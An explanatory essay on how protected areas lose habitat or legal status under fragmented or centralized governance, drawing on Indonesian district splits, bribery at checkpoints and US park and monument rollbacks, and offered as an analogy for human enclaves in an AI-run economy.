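# Protected areas under fragmented governance, and what they imply for human enclaves in an AI economy

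## What protected areas are and how they are lost

A protected area, or reserve, is a place managed for the long-term conservation of nature, such as a national park, wildlife refuge or forest reserve. Official world statistics use the definition of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which also requires clear boundaries and lets managers rely on law or other effective means. Each reserve is an attempt to keep a place out of an economy that could often make more money from it. Several proposals from 2026 would similarly keep land or work for humans in an economy where AI does most of the production. The record of reserves bears on whether the boundary of such a domain, or human enclave, would last beside a far more productive neighbor, and on what kind of government would best defend it. The comparison is loose, because people, unlike trees, can vote, sue and organize.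 Still, reserves offer many thousands of boundaries under many kinds of authority, and satellite images show which ones held.

By June 2026 conserved areas covered 18.4 percent of the world's land, up from 7.7 percent in 1990, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global trends in conserved areas* (2026). Formal reserves covered 17.3 percent, and the rest was land such as military ranges and drinking-water catchments, which shelters wildlife whatever its official purpose. In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on nature, agreed to conserve at least 30 percent of both land and sea by 2030. Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030* (2026) estimates that existing pledges would bring the totals to about 27 percent of land and 12 percent of sea. *COP17* (Dwyer, 2026), a summary of the UN's review,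 lists a lack of finance and capacity among the obstacles.

The target also asks for effective management, but fewer than 7 percent of protected and conserved areas have a reported assessment of it, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). Governments have designated about 10 percent of the ocean as protected, while Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026) puts the effectively protected share at 3.5 percent. Conservationists use the term "paper park" for a reserve that exists in law but that nobody defends.

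### Encroachment and legal change

Campaign for Nature cites an assessment of more than 160,000 reserves on land, of which 73 percent lost habitat between 2003 and 2019. This figure does not distinguish losses that the rules forbade from losses that they allowed, a difference that matters for preventing further losses.

Encroachment is use of a reserve that its rules forbid, such as logging, mining, farming, settlement or poaching. Reserves can also be lost through legal change, in which a government alters the rules before anyone disturbs the land. PADDDtracker, a public database, records these changes as protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement (PADDD). A government downgrades a reserve by loosening the limits on what people may do there, downsizes it by redrawing the boundary to leave land out, and degazettes it by removing its legal status altogether.

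If a crew quarries illegally in a park, that is encroachment, regardless of how much stone it takes or how little the rangers care. If a ministry issues a permit for quarrying that the governing law prohibits, PADDDtracker counts a downgrade, even if no digging ever starts. More rangers might stop the illegal crew, but they can't stop a crew with a permit.

Encroachment can also lead to legal change. The causes recorded in PADDDtracker include damage so severe that a reserve no longer serves its purpose, and the authorization of settlements that the rules used to prohibit. Once enough people have cleared and settled a corner of a park, a government may find it easier to redraw the boundary than to evict them. Not every legal change harms nature. The database includes cases where a state restored land rights to residents whom the reserve had displaced, and others where officials redrew several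 reserves at once to protect wildlife better. A count of legal changes therefore shows how often governments weakened or withdrew protection, but measuring damage on the ground requires separate evidence.

### Who holds authority over a reserve

Decentralization means a national government transfers authority to local governments or local users. Fragmented governance means several bodies share authority over a reserve and none of them bears all the harm if it is lost. People use both terms loosely to cover three arrangements that give officials and residents quite different reasons to protect a forest.

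One cause of loss is competition among local governments. Suppose ten districts each control part of a forest, and each can let loggers in, either by licensing them or by ignoring illegal logging. A district that does so keeps the fees and jobs, while much of the damage to rivers, wildlife and climate falls on people elsewhere. Its officials also know that if they refuse, the sawmill can buy from the district next door. The danger comes from these incentives. Dividing the forest would not by itself raise the expected loss, since a single national ministry can make one bad decision about all of it.

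Different bodies may also make and enforce the law. A national parliament can forbid clearing but leave enforcement to a provincial forest service or the local police, so the law may be strict while ranger posts are empty. Even where a national agency does its own inspections, it may need local help. Börner, Kis-Katos and colleagues (2015), in *Post-Crackdown Effectiveness of Field-Based Forest Law Enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that federal inspections in 2009 and 2010 significantly reduced total clearing in only two of six states, and suggested that closer cooperation between national and state authorities might improve the result.

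Under control by local users, the villagers or Indigenous communities who hunt, graze animals or cut wood in a forest decide who may take what. Unlike a distant ministry, they live with the consequences of overuse, but they may also need the income from clearing the forest more than the ministry does. PADDDtracker counts a handover of authority to a community as a downgrade only if the law also permits more activity in the reserve and the land stays in the national system.

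A useful way to compare these arrangements is to count gatekeepers, meaning bodies whose permission or inaction is enough to let encroachment happen. A government that looks unified may contain several. For example, an environment ministry may control the forest while a mining ministry controls everything under it, and either can then open the reserve. Each additional gatekeeper adds another way for protection to fail. But extra bodies make the reserve safer when all of them must consent to a change, as when abolishing a park requires a vote of parliament that the courts then uphold.

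### When encroachment pays

Somebody who thinks of clearing protected forest can weigh what the land will earn against what punishment may cost. Börner and colleagues put this as a condition, which they adapt from the economist Gary Becker's work on crime. Clearing pays when

π > p × F

where π is the net gain per hectare, p is the chance that the authorities detect the clearing and punish it, and F is the fine per hectare. Take a gain of $400 and a fine of $5,000. If the chance of punishment is 5 percent, the expected penalty is $250 and clearing pays. At 10 percent the expected penalty is $500, and it does not.

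The sum assumes that offenders pay their fines. In Brazil between 2008 and 2010, the authorities collected 0.3 percent of the value of the fines that the federal environmental agency, IBAMA, had issued. Börner and colleagues therefore extend the condition to

π > p × (qF + C)

where q is the share of fines that the state collects and C is the money value of other sanctions, such as the seizure of equipment or a ban on farm credit. With q at 0.3 percent, the $5,000 fine is worth $15. At a 10 percent chance of punishment, the other sanctions would have to cost the offender nearly $4,000 a hectare before clearing stopped paying.

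Enforcement cost is the cost of detecting and deterring encroachment, usually given per square kilometer per year. Most of that money goes to raising p. Becker advised saving money by setting high fines, since raising a fine costs less than adding patrols. Later economists found limits to this approach, including fairness, and high fines also give offenders a reason to hide. Clearings in the Amazon became smaller over the years, and Börner and colleagues note the suggestion that land users were responding to enforcement that had targeted large clearings.

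A richer neighbor changes π. If the land in the example came to be worth $4,000 a hectare to an outsider, ten times as much as before, the same $5,000 fine would deter only if the authorities punished at least 80 percent of offenders, even if every fine were paid in full. Few reserves come close to that rate. *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* notes that arrest rates for hunters and detection rates for snares are typically very low. Managers therefore mostly have to hope that the sight of patrols keeps people out.

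People respond to more than the odds of being caught and the size of the fine. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, a review of the field, adds the speed of punishment to its likelihood and severity, and stresses that offenders act on the risk they perceive. For *Profiling unauthorized natural resource users for better targeting of conservation interventions*, researchers asked 17 local focus groups at Bwindi, a national park in Uganda, what kept people from taking resources illegally. Law enforcement ranked first overall. But in communities that felt they had gained substantially and fairly from the park, its benefits ranked higher, and one group beside the tourism center put law enforcement last of twelve deterrents, nine of which were benefits from the park. The study had too few data to confirm this pattern statistically, but the pattern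 is consistent with the condition, since a household with tourist income has more to lose.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

A simple comparison of land clearing inside and outside a reserve usually overstates how much clearing the reserve prevents, because governments tend to protect land that few people want.

In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested whether the features of a square kilometer of land predicted its protection in each of 147 countries, which were all those with at least 100 square kilometers of reserves in their data. Slope predicted protection in 132 countries, and in 107 of those, reserves tended to be on steeper land. Distance from roads predicted it in 134, and in 108 of those, reserves tended to be farther away. The pattern for distance from cities was similar. Reserves also tended to be at higher elevations, though less consistently, and their tendency to be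 on poor farmland was too weak to count as a general rule. When they combined these features into one score for how likely a place was to be in a reserve, they found that in the median country, land in reserves scored three times as high as other land.

They also found that the strictest reserves, IUCN categories I and II, stood on steeper, higher and more remote land than the rest. This could explain some of the lower habitat loss in those two categories, which Campaign for Nature's assessment offers as evidence that effective protection works. Strict rules may well have helped too.

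Researchers need to know what would have happened to the same land without protection. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so they estimate it by matching. For each protected parcel, they find unprotected parcels with similar slope, soil, distance from roads and other traits, and use the clearing there to estimate how much of the protected parcel would have been cleared.

Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring the effectiveness of protected-area networks in reducing deforestation*, applied the method to Costa Rica's famous park system for the years 1960 to 1997. They estimated that about 10 percent of the protected forest would have been lost without protection, and that the other nine-tenths would have stood anyway. Conventional comparisons overstated the amount of forest saved by more than 65 percent, so a true figure of 10 percent would appear as more than 16 percent.

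Matching can only balance measured features, so the estimate may still be wrong if officials chose park sites for a reason missing from the data. Andam and colleagues tested how strong such a hidden bias would have to be to overturn their conclusions, and the conclusions held up. Results from work elsewhere vary widely. *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* gathers estimates from four countries, and *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design* gives one for Colombia.

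| Place and period | Estimated effect of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 1960–1997 | About 10% of protected forest saved | Andam and colleagues |
| Costa Rica, 2000–2005 | 0.9–1.23% | *Emerging Evidence* |
| Brazilian Amazon, 2000–2008 | 2% | *Emerging Evidence* |
| Chile, 1986–2011 | 4–5% against private land, no reduction against public land | *Emerging Evidence* |
| Indonesia, 2000–2012 | 1.1% on average; single parks from 5.3% to −3.4% | *Emerging Evidence* |
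| Colombia, 15 years | 1.54% of forest lost in reserves, 2.61% on matched land | *Effects of spatial autocorrelation* |

These effects are larger than they look. The later Costa Rican estimate covers five years and the earlier one covers 37, so the annual forest savings are similar. In Colombia the gap is only about one percentage point, but reserves lost 40 percent less forest than similar land outside. The negative figure for one Indonesian park means that it did worse than the unprotected land it was matched with.

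Correcting for location often lowers the estimated benefit of protection, but it can also raise it. Joppa and Pfaff's later work, as summarized in *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes*, found that matching lowered the estimated effect in 80 percent of countries, although protection still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75 percent. *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover* reports that matching lowered the estimates for Indonesia, Malaysia and Myanmar but raised them for Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia. It also reports that reserves across the region lost about a third as much forest as comparable land between 2000 and 2018.

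How much forest a reserve saves depends largely on the pressure to clear it. *Evaluating Interactions of Forest Conservation Policies on Avoided Deforestation* presents evidence that, in both Costa Rica and Brazil, reserves near roads and cities save more forest than remote ones, provided that somebody enforces the rules. A remote park can therefore keep all its trees while having prevented almost no clearing, and a damaged park at the edge of a city may have prevented a great deal. Survival alone is poor evidence that a boundary is strong, and the same caution would apply to a human enclave on land that no machine-run business had yet wanted.

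Protection may also push clearing elsewhere, which researchers call leakage. If a park saves 100 hectares but loggers clear 40 extra hectares next door, the net saving is 60. A researcher who used the neighboring land as the comparison would estimate a saving of 140 hectares, because the extra 40 hectares cleared there would look like clearing the park had prevented. Andam and colleagues found negligible leakage in Costa Rica, which supports their estimate, but that finding may not hold in countries where loggers can move more easily.

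Most of this evidence concerns tree cover, and a forest can look intact from a satellite after poachers have killed its large animals. *Evidence Review on Forest Conservation* (Bertzky, Bonfils and colleagues, 2025) mapped research on developing countries published from 1990 to 2024 and found that most outcomes concerned forest cover or livelihoods.

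## Indonesia: more district governments, more logging in reserves

Between 2000 and 2008, the number of districts on Indonesia's main forest islands (Sumatra, Indonesian Borneo, Sulawesi and Papua) grew from 189 to 312. District governments there had just gained control over much of the logging. *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (Burgess, Hansen and colleagues, 2012) compared forest clearing before and after new districts were added, which happened at different times in different provinces. It found that, on average, an added district meant more clearing in its province, even in national parks. This is strong evidence that dividing authority can harm reserves, but much weaker evidence for central control, because many parks had already lost a great deal of forest under the national government.

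### How the districts gained control

Under President Suharto, who ruled for 32 years, the Ministry of Forestry in Jakarta managed a Forest Estate of 143 million hectares, about three-quarters of the national territory. It awarded most of the logging rights to a few conglomerates with close ties to the regime. District governments carried out Jakarta's decisions and received little of the money.

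Suharto fell in May 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. Amid fears that the country would break apart, laws passed in 1999 gave roughly 300 district governments about a quarter of the national budget and authority over most public affairs, starting in 2001. The district forest offices had been branches of the forestry ministry, but now each answered to the district head, or bupati.

Many district heads (bupatis) began issuing logging permits before 2001, under national rules from early 1999 that let them license areas of up to 100 hectares. *Decentralization of Forest Administration in Indonesia* (2006), a history by the Center for International Forestry Research (CIFOR), reports that Bulungan district in East Kalimantan had 39 permits in operation in 1999 and 585 a year later. It also reports that Malinau, in the same province, issued permits for about 56,000 hectares in ten months,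 before it had its own forestry service.

The ministry suspended the rule behind these permits in April 2000. Many districts stopped issuing them for a few months, then resumed. Berau district got around the ministry by creating a new permit for private land outside the Forest Estate, and then helped villagers obtain title to forested land. In October 2000 a senior ministry official threatened to sue several bupatis, but nothing came of it. The ministry began to regain some of its powers only in 2002, through regulations that restricted what districts could license.

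Many people in the districts thought a share of the timber money was long overdue. In much of Kalimantan, logging companies now paid nearby communities 10,000 to 60,000 rupiah (roughly $1 to $7) per cubic meter of wood. Officials profited too. Timber brokers in East Kalimantan told CIFOR's researchers that they had to pay for every signature on a permit, sometimes as much as 50 million rupiah, then about $5,850.

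Meanwhile, districts began to split. Suharto-era districts were often huge, and some contained several ethnic groups living in separate areas. The new national grants also included a fixed sum for each district, so an area received more money if it was divided into two districts.

### Why more sellers means more logging

Burgess and colleagues treat the districts of a province as rival sellers of permission to log, whether through legal permits or bribes to ignore illegal felling. Logging companies can work in any district, at a cost of c per cubic meter, and they sell the wood within the province at a price p that falls as the total quantity Q rises. A provincial market is a reasonable assumption because Indonesia has banned the export of raw logs since 2001, and provincial boundaries tend to follow mountain ranges and river basins, so most logs go to nearby mills. Because companies compete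 for permission to log, they will pay up to p − c per cubic meter, leaving the profit with the officials.

Each district decides how much logging to permit, taking the other districts' sales as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. Suppose a province sells permits for 100 truckloads at $50 each, and one more load would lower the price to $49. A single district that sold all 100 would earn $49 from the extra load but lose $100 on the rest, so it would refuse. If five districts each sold 20, a district that allowed the extra load would earn $49 from it and lose only $20 on its other loads. The other four would lose $80 between them, but each would have the same incentive to permit more logging.

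The bupati also runs a risk. If a district permits more than its legal quota, there is some chance φ that the authorities find out, in which case the bupati loses the future income from office, r. A district that permits a quantity q does best when

q × p′ + p − c − φ′r = 0

Here p′ is the change in price from one more cubic meter, which is negative, and φ′ is the added chance of detection. With n identical districts, each sells Q/n. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, so that a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity that mills buy by ε percent. If ε is constant, then p′ = −p/(εQ), and the condition becomes

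p × (1 − 1/(nε)) = c + φ′r

Assume that each extra load adds the same amount to the risk, so that the right-hand side stays fixed. As n rises, the term in brackets rises, so p has to fall, and mills buy more wood. Differentiating gives the proportional increase in logging per added district:

(1/Q) × (dQ/dn) = 1/(n² − n/ε)

Burgess and colleagues estimate ε at about 2.3 from how much clearing rose and log prices fell after a district split. With that value, the formula implies that adding a district increases logging by 1/(25 − 2.2), or 4.4 percent, in a province with five districts, and by 1/(81 − 3.9), or 1.3 percent, in a province with nine.

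The first few splits therefore cause most of the extra logging. On the same assumptions, a single district would allow 27 percent of the logging that unlimited competition would produce, two districts would allow 57 percent, five 81 percent and nine 89 percent. Merging two of nine districts would reduce logging only slightly. The single district would limit logging to keep the price of its permits high, not to protect the forest.

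How well the formula fits depends on which districts one counts. In 2000 the forest islands had nine districts per province, and at that number the predicted effect is only a third of the 3.9 percent that Burgess and colleagues measured. They use 5.5 instead, because only 116 districts in the 21 provinces were producing logs in 2001. That gives about 3.6 percent with an elasticity of 2.3. (Their own figure is 3.4 percent, which is what the formula yields with the higher elasticity of 5.2 that they derive from official logging records alone.)

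Leaving out districts that produce no logs is reasonable, since a city without forest has no logging to sell. But the measured effect is for an added district of any kind, and after three years it was more than twice the prediction. The model gets the direction and rough size of the effect right, but the close match in the first year is weak evidence that it is more accurate than that.

The model also predicts that, if the risk of punishment is small, officials should collect bribes worth 1/(nε) of the price of wood, or about 8 percent. Burgess and colleagues compare this with fieldwork from Kalimantan. In one district, bribes came to perhaps 2 to 6 percent of the price. In another, the district government charged official fees on illegal timber worth 8 to 16 percent of the price, which went to its treasury. These figures are rough, but they are in the same range as the prediction.

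### What the satellites recorded

Official logging statistics were unreliable because, by one estimate, 60 to 80 percent of Indonesian logging involved something illegal. Burgess and colleagues used satellite images to classify 34.6 million squares of land, each 250 meters across, as cleared or not in each year from 2001 to 2008. They counted a square as cleared only if the estimated probability of clearing was above 90 percent. This method detects clear-cutting but can miss the logging of single valuable trees, which leaves the canopy mostly intact, so it understates total logging.

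They then asked whether clearing in a province rose when it gained a district, compared with the same province at other times and with other provinces on its island in the same year. Districts that split may differ from those that don't, so the comparison relies on when districts split. A split needed the agreement of the district and provincial governments and then a special law from the national parliament, and the time this took varied. A national moratorium from 2004 to 2006 delayed some splits further. The year of a split was unrelated to a district's population, forest cover or earlier rate of clearing, and clearing did not start to rise before the split. When the researchers allowed each province its own trend, the immediate effect was no longer statistically significant, but the three-year effect was.

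The table gives their estimates of the extra clearing from one added district.

| Type of forest | At once | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| All forest | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Production and conversion forest, where some logging is legal | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Conservation forest, much of it national parks | 9.8% | 15.1% |
| Protection forest, meant to safeguard watersheds | 0.9% (not significant) | 5.1% (not significant) |

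Log prices fell by 3.3 percent over the three years, as the model predicts.

The large percentage for conservation forest applies to a small base. Between 2000 and 2008, conservation forest lost 2.4 percent of its area, compared with 5.9 percent for production forest. The parks may have lost less because of their legal status, or because many are hard to reach.

Two other explanations fit the evidence less well than competition between districts. One is that loggers might take advantage of the time a new district needs to set up a forest office. Clearing should then jump and subside, and it should be worst in the part of the old district that gets the new government. Burgess and colleagues found instead that the effect grew over three years and was about the same in both parts. The other explanation is that a province with more districts might bargain for a larger legal quota, but that would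 not explain more clearing where all logging is illegal.

A surge in demand alone can't explain the increase in logging, because it would have pushed prices up, and prices fell. Permanently weaker enforcement could still explain it, since that would also put more wood on the market. Two small forest offices may always be worse at their job than one large one, and comparing the two halves of a split district would not reveal this.

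Better evidence for competition comes from other districts in the same province, which increased their clearing right away when one district split. Burgess and colleagues interpret this as rivals selling more before the new competitor enters the market. Mills may also have turned to these districts for wood because the split temporarily disrupted legal logging in the district that divided. On balance, competition explains the results best, but some of the effect may have other causes.

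### Who controlled the parks

The ministry, not the districts, always had legal authority over conservation forest, but clearing there still rose when the number of districts outside the parks increased.

Splitting districts affected logging in national parks because district forest offices oversaw the transport of logs to sawmills. They issued transport permits, checked them on the roads and posted staff at sawmill gates, so a crew that cut down trees in a park could not easily sell them without the district's cooperation. In principle, both the ministry's rangers inside the parks and the district officials outside could stop illegal logging. If the rangers had been stopping most loggers, splitting the districts would have made little difference. The large effect suggests that the rangers were stopping few and that district enforcement mattered more.

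This account does not easily explain the result for protection forest. District offices patrolled that land themselves, so their incentives should have mattered at least as much there, but the estimated effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Steep watershed land may hold less timber worth stealing. The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors that imply effects after three years of roughly 4 to 26 percent for conservation forest and −2 to 12 percent for protection forest. Because these ranges overlap, the data do not establish that protection forest was any safer.

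The incentives of district heads also depended on what else they could lose. Indonesia's districts receive a share of oil and gas revenue, which varies from year to year. Burgess and colleagues found that each extra dollar of this revenue per person reduced clearing by 0.3 percent overall, and by 0.6 percent in conservation and protection forest. This fits the model, in which officials are less willing to risk losing their office when it is more lucrative.

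After three years, however, the effect had gone. Burgess and colleagues suggest that oil money changed who held power. Districts with more of it had fewer candidates for bupati, and the winners had larger coalitions behind them, so they may have had more supporters to reward. Schemes that pay local governments to conserve forest might lose their effect in the same way. But the oil money arrived whether or not a district protected its trees, and payments that depend on the state of the forest could work better.

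Voters can also restrain officials. *Political Economy and Conservation* (Olken, 2023), a lecture by one of the economists behind the district study, presents later research on forest fires, which people often light to clear land. The area burned was about 66 percent larger in the year after a district election than in the election year. Officials seem to control fires when voters are likely to hold them responsible and to relax afterward. The pattern came mainly from production forest, and the researchers found no clear pattern in protected forest.

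### One consent or all of them

The model depends on the assumption that a logging company needs the consent of only one district. The district where the company cut the trees could issue false transport papers, and officials in any other districts the truck passed through on its way to the mill would have had trouble telling them from real ones. If every district on the route had been able to stop the truck and demand its own payment, more districts could have meant less logging.

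Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, studied that situation on the roads between Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, and the city of Medan. Their surveyors rode along on 304 truck journeys and saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station staff. Drivers had to get past every checkpoint, so when an officer discouraged a trip by raising his bribe, most of the lost income would have gone to officers at other checkpoints. Each officer therefore charged more than was best for the officers as a group, and drivers paid more in total than a single officer in charge of the whole road would have demanded.

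A simple example shows how the two cases have opposite effects. Suppose loggers would send 100 − P truckloads if their bribes came to $P a load, and that granting permission costs officials nothing. A single authority earns most by charging $50 a load, and 50 loads go through. If four rival districts can each grant permission, competition lowers the price to $20, and 80 loads go through. If loggers instead need permission from all four of a series of checkpoints, each checkpoint charges $20, the total is $80, and only 20 loads go through.

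| Number of authorities | Loads if one consent is enough | Loads if every consent is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 |

These numbers assume that the authorities act independently. If one boss set all the bribes, the total would be $50 in every row.

A peace agreement in 2005 let Olken and Barron test the theory. The government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, and on one of the two roads the number of checkpoints in the province fell from about 31 per trip to fewer than three. In neighboring North Sumatra, where the troops stayed, the number of checkpoints hardly changed, but officers began charging more. When the expected number of checkpoints on a trip fell by 10 percent, the average bribe at each rose by roughly 5 to 8 percent. In most estimates the higher bribes replaced only part of the lost payments, so total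 bribes per trip fell, as expected if officers set their bribes independently. Some estimates were also consistent with a full offset, which would suggest coordination. Because the study measured bribes, it supports the reasoning about prices but does not show that checkpoints reduce traffic, let alone logging.

Indonesia's districts competed with one another, but within each district an applicant for a logging permit typically needed signatures from the village head or customary leaders, the subdistrict head, the forest service and finally the bupati (district head). By this logic, adding a district would increase logging, while requiring another signature would reduce it. Whether an outsider can choose the most willing authority matters more than how many authorities surround a reserve.

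If better paperwork let officials along the road recognize a false transport permit, the logger would need their cooperation as well. They might stop the truck, or they might ask for a bribe, and a rich enough buyer could pay them all.

### The parks under central rule

Burgess and colleagues measured what happened when the number of districts grew after Jakarta had already given up much of its control. They did not compare district rule with Suharto's rule, and the evidence on that earlier period is bleak.

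*Lowland Forest Loss in Protected Areas of Indonesian Borneo* (Curran, Trigg and colleagues, 2004) combined satellite images with field surveys and found that Kalimantan's protected lowland forests shrank by more than 56 percent, or over 29,000 square kilometers, between 1985 and 2001. The central government was in control for most of that period.

Curran and colleagues mainly blame the timber industry rather than small farmers or new roads, the usual causes of forest loss in the tropics. Few people lived near these forests, and paved roads were scarce. The industry had logged its own concessions too fast, and by 2003 only six of the 72 original concessions in the province of West Kalimantan were still active. By 1999–2000 the province's plywood mills had more than double the capacity that the concessions could supply, and companies made up part of the shortage with timber from the parks.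 More than three-quarters of the 18 logging operations that the researchers surveyed between 1999 and 2001 had cut timber in protected areas or received it from there.

Loggers and oil palm companies first cleared most of the lowland forest in the ten kilometers around Gunung Palung, a national park on the province's coast. After 1999, when about three-quarters of that forest was gone, clearing inside the park accelerated to 9.5 percent a year. Outsiders had left much of the park alone while timber was easier to get nearby.

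The acceleration also coincided with the collapse of central authority, so data from one park aren't enough to separate the two causes. Curran and colleagues hold the districts partly responsible for the logging that followed. They estimate that in the first half of 2001, six districts in West Kalimantan opened about 1,750 square kilometers to small-scale logging, mostly in protected lowlands or expired concessions.

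Sumatra's managed protected areas had also lost forest under central rule. In the 1990s they lost it about as fast as the island's logging concessions did, according to research described in Mongabay's *Conservation areas failing to protect forests better than logging concessions in Sumatra* (2012).

National totals also complicate the idea that forest loss simply worsened under the districts. Mongabay's *40% of lowland forests in Sumatra and Indonesian Borneo cleared* (2009) reports satellite estimates by Matthew Hansen, who also worked on the district study. He estimated clearing at 1.78 million hectares a year in the 1990s and 0.71 million from 2000 to 2005, though it had risen back to a million by the end of that period. The extraordinary fires of 1997 and 1998 make the drop look larger. Total clearing can fall even if each new district raises it above what it would otherwise have been,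 and Burgess and colleagues estimated only the effect of new districts.

Indonesia's worst recorded rate of forest degradation, 2.83 million hectares a year, covers 1996 to 2000. The districts had no real power over forests for most of that period, but Policy Forum (2015), an Australian policy website, links the rate to decentralization.

### Back to the provinces

Under Law 23 of 2014, Indonesia took most of these powers back from the districts. Provinces issue the permits, and the national government sets the standards and checks the results. Districts kept little besides certain forest parks. Wicaksono (2022), in *Forestry Affairs In The Law Of The Republic Of Indonesia Number 23*, concludes that the national government now holds the most authority over forests and the districts the least.

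The reform should help if competition between districts was the problem. Taken literally, the model implies that replacing 5.5 competing sellers with one provincial seller would cut logging by about two-thirds. This estimate goes far beyond the range of the data, and it assumes that district officials lost control of roads and sawmills and that companies cannot move to a more lenient province. A single provincial office would still have an incentive to sell some permits, and a corrupt governor can now do more damage than a corrupt bupati could.

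Forest loss has fallen since the law passed. The loss of primary forest, meaning old forest that people have never cleared, began to decline in 2016 (Di Gregorio 2023). But 2015 and 2016 were dry years with many fires, so some decline was likely regardless of who issued the permits.

Research has not yet estimated the effect of the new arrangements as clearly as the effect of district splits. Sari, Sujianto and colleagues (2025), in *Forest Loss and Authority*, attribute Indonesia's deforestation partly to changes in governance, particularly the transfer of authority over forests. The size of that effect is hard to establish because the law applied to the whole country at once. Burgess and colleagues could compare provinces that gained a district in one year with provinces that had not yet gained one, but a nationwide reform leaves no such comparison group.

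A study in Sulawesi comes closer to a local test. It examined the effect of forest management units, the field offices that look after particular stretches of forest. CIFOR Forests News' *Sulawesi study finds local forest management units don't impact deforestation* reports that these offices had no significant effect on deforestation overall. Those already in place did seem to reduce losses from fire in 2015 and 2016, when their job included coordinating the response to fires. Offices that opened later showed no such benefit.

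## Legal rollback of parks in the United States and worldwide

Indonesia's parks mostly kept their legal status while loggers cut down their trees. A national government can also take away that status. In the United States, one federal government owns most national parkland, writes the rules and employs the rangers. Congress still removed about a third of Yosemite within 16 years of making it a national park, and President Donald Trump has twice removed most of Bears Ears, a national monument in Utah that Native American tribes had asked the government to create.

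*The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) counted 269 legal rollbacks of American federal reserves between 1892 and 2017, and 3,749 worldwide by 2018. These totals count trivial and huge changes alike, so they are a poor guide to how much protection nature lost. The American cases show more clearly what happens when one government controls a reserve. No rival authority can sell permission to use the land, but a single election can be enough to open it to development.

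### Yosemite

Yosemite became a national park in 1890. Two years later Congress allowed wagon roads through it, and in 1901 it allowed power lines, dams and pipes. In 1905 it removed about 30 percent of the park's area to let in loggers and miners, and it removed more in 1906. The two cuts totaled 1,309 square kilometers, or 34 percent of the original park, according to Qin, Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019) in *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement as a threat*. Congress added 293 square kilometers elsewhere as partial compensation. In 1913 it approved a dam in the park's Hetch Hetchy Valley.

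In 1964 Congress restored protection to 57 percent of the lost land by making it wilderness areas, which other managers run. The forest that stayed unprotected is now more broken up by roads than the forest in the park or the wilderness areas. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that restoring protection works. It probably helped, but Congress reserved wilderness status for land largely without roads, so some of the difference must have existed before 1964.

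The dam still stands. Its reservoir has covered the valley floor for about a century, while the park around it has grown several times.

### The Arctic refuge

Oil companies and Alaskan politicians have long wanted to drill on the coastal plain of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, in far northeastern Alaska. Over 30 years, 114 proposals to open the refuge failed before one succeeded in 2017 as part of a tax law. Congress passed that law through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 of 100 votes that most contested bills need.

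The government sold the first leases in 2021, canceled leases in 2023 and reversed the cancellations under the next president. Patteson (2026) reports in *Little interest in first Trump lease sale in Alaska wildlife refuge* that a 2025 law requires at least four more sales by 2035.

At the first of these, in June 2026, the government offered 688,829 acres. Two companies bid, taking 72,049 acres for $3.74 million, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Holds First Successful Coastal Plain Oil and Gas Lease Sale*. The bureau, which runs the sales, called this strong industry interest. Critics called it tepid, according to AP's *Limited interest in latest oil and gas lease sale* (2026). The figures support the critics, since the two companies took about a tenth of the land at roughly $52 an acre, and one was owned by the state of Alaska. Since 2017, weak demand may have protected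 the coastal plain more than the law has.

### Two monuments in Utah

Opening the Arctic refuge took an act of Congress. For national monuments, one signature may be enough. The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets a president declare a monument on federal land without asking Congress, and presidents have used it to protect very large areas. Bill Clinton created Grand Staircase-Escalante in 1996, partly to prevent coal mining, and Barack Obama created Bears Ears 20 years later. The table shows what happened to both, in millions of acres. (A million acres is about 4,050 square kilometers.)

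| Date | President | Bears Ears | Grand Staircase-Escalante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2017 | Obama | 1.35 | 1.87 |
| December 2017 | Trump | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| October 2021 | Biden | 1.36 | 1.87 |
| July 2026 | Trump | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The 2026 cuts removed about 2.9 million acres, or 11,800 square kilometers. That is three-quarters of the 15,555 square kilometers removed by all recorded American rollbacks between 1892 and 2017. However, much of the land cut in 2026 had already lost protection once.

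The administration relies on a clause of the Antiquities Act that limits a monument to the smallest area compatible with the care of the objects it protects. The White House's *Modifying the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument* (2026) argues that earlier proclamations listed generic scenery, such as plateaus and cliffs, and that other federal laws already protect much of what matters. For instance, more than 800,000 acres of the old monument are wilderness study areas, which the government must keep fit for possible designation as wilderness. The proclamation also cites a greater need for domestic minerals than in 2017, and it opened the excluded land to mining claims after 60 days, subject to other laws and existing rights.

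Opponents argue that the president had no power to do this. In a court complaint, the environmental group NRDC (2026) and nine other organizations point out that the Constitution gives Congress authority over federal land. In their reading, Congress used the Antiquities Act to give the president the power to declare monuments and reserve land for them, but kept the power to abolish them.

The lawsuits over the 2017 cuts might have settled the question, but the court paused them when President Joe Biden restored the boundaries. A federal judge revived them in October 2026 and ordered the government to give 48 hours' notice before any work that disturbs the excluded land (Knox, 2026, *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*). By then prospectors had filed mining claims there. In November five tribes filed two more suits (Abourezk, 2026, *Tribes sue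 Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments*).

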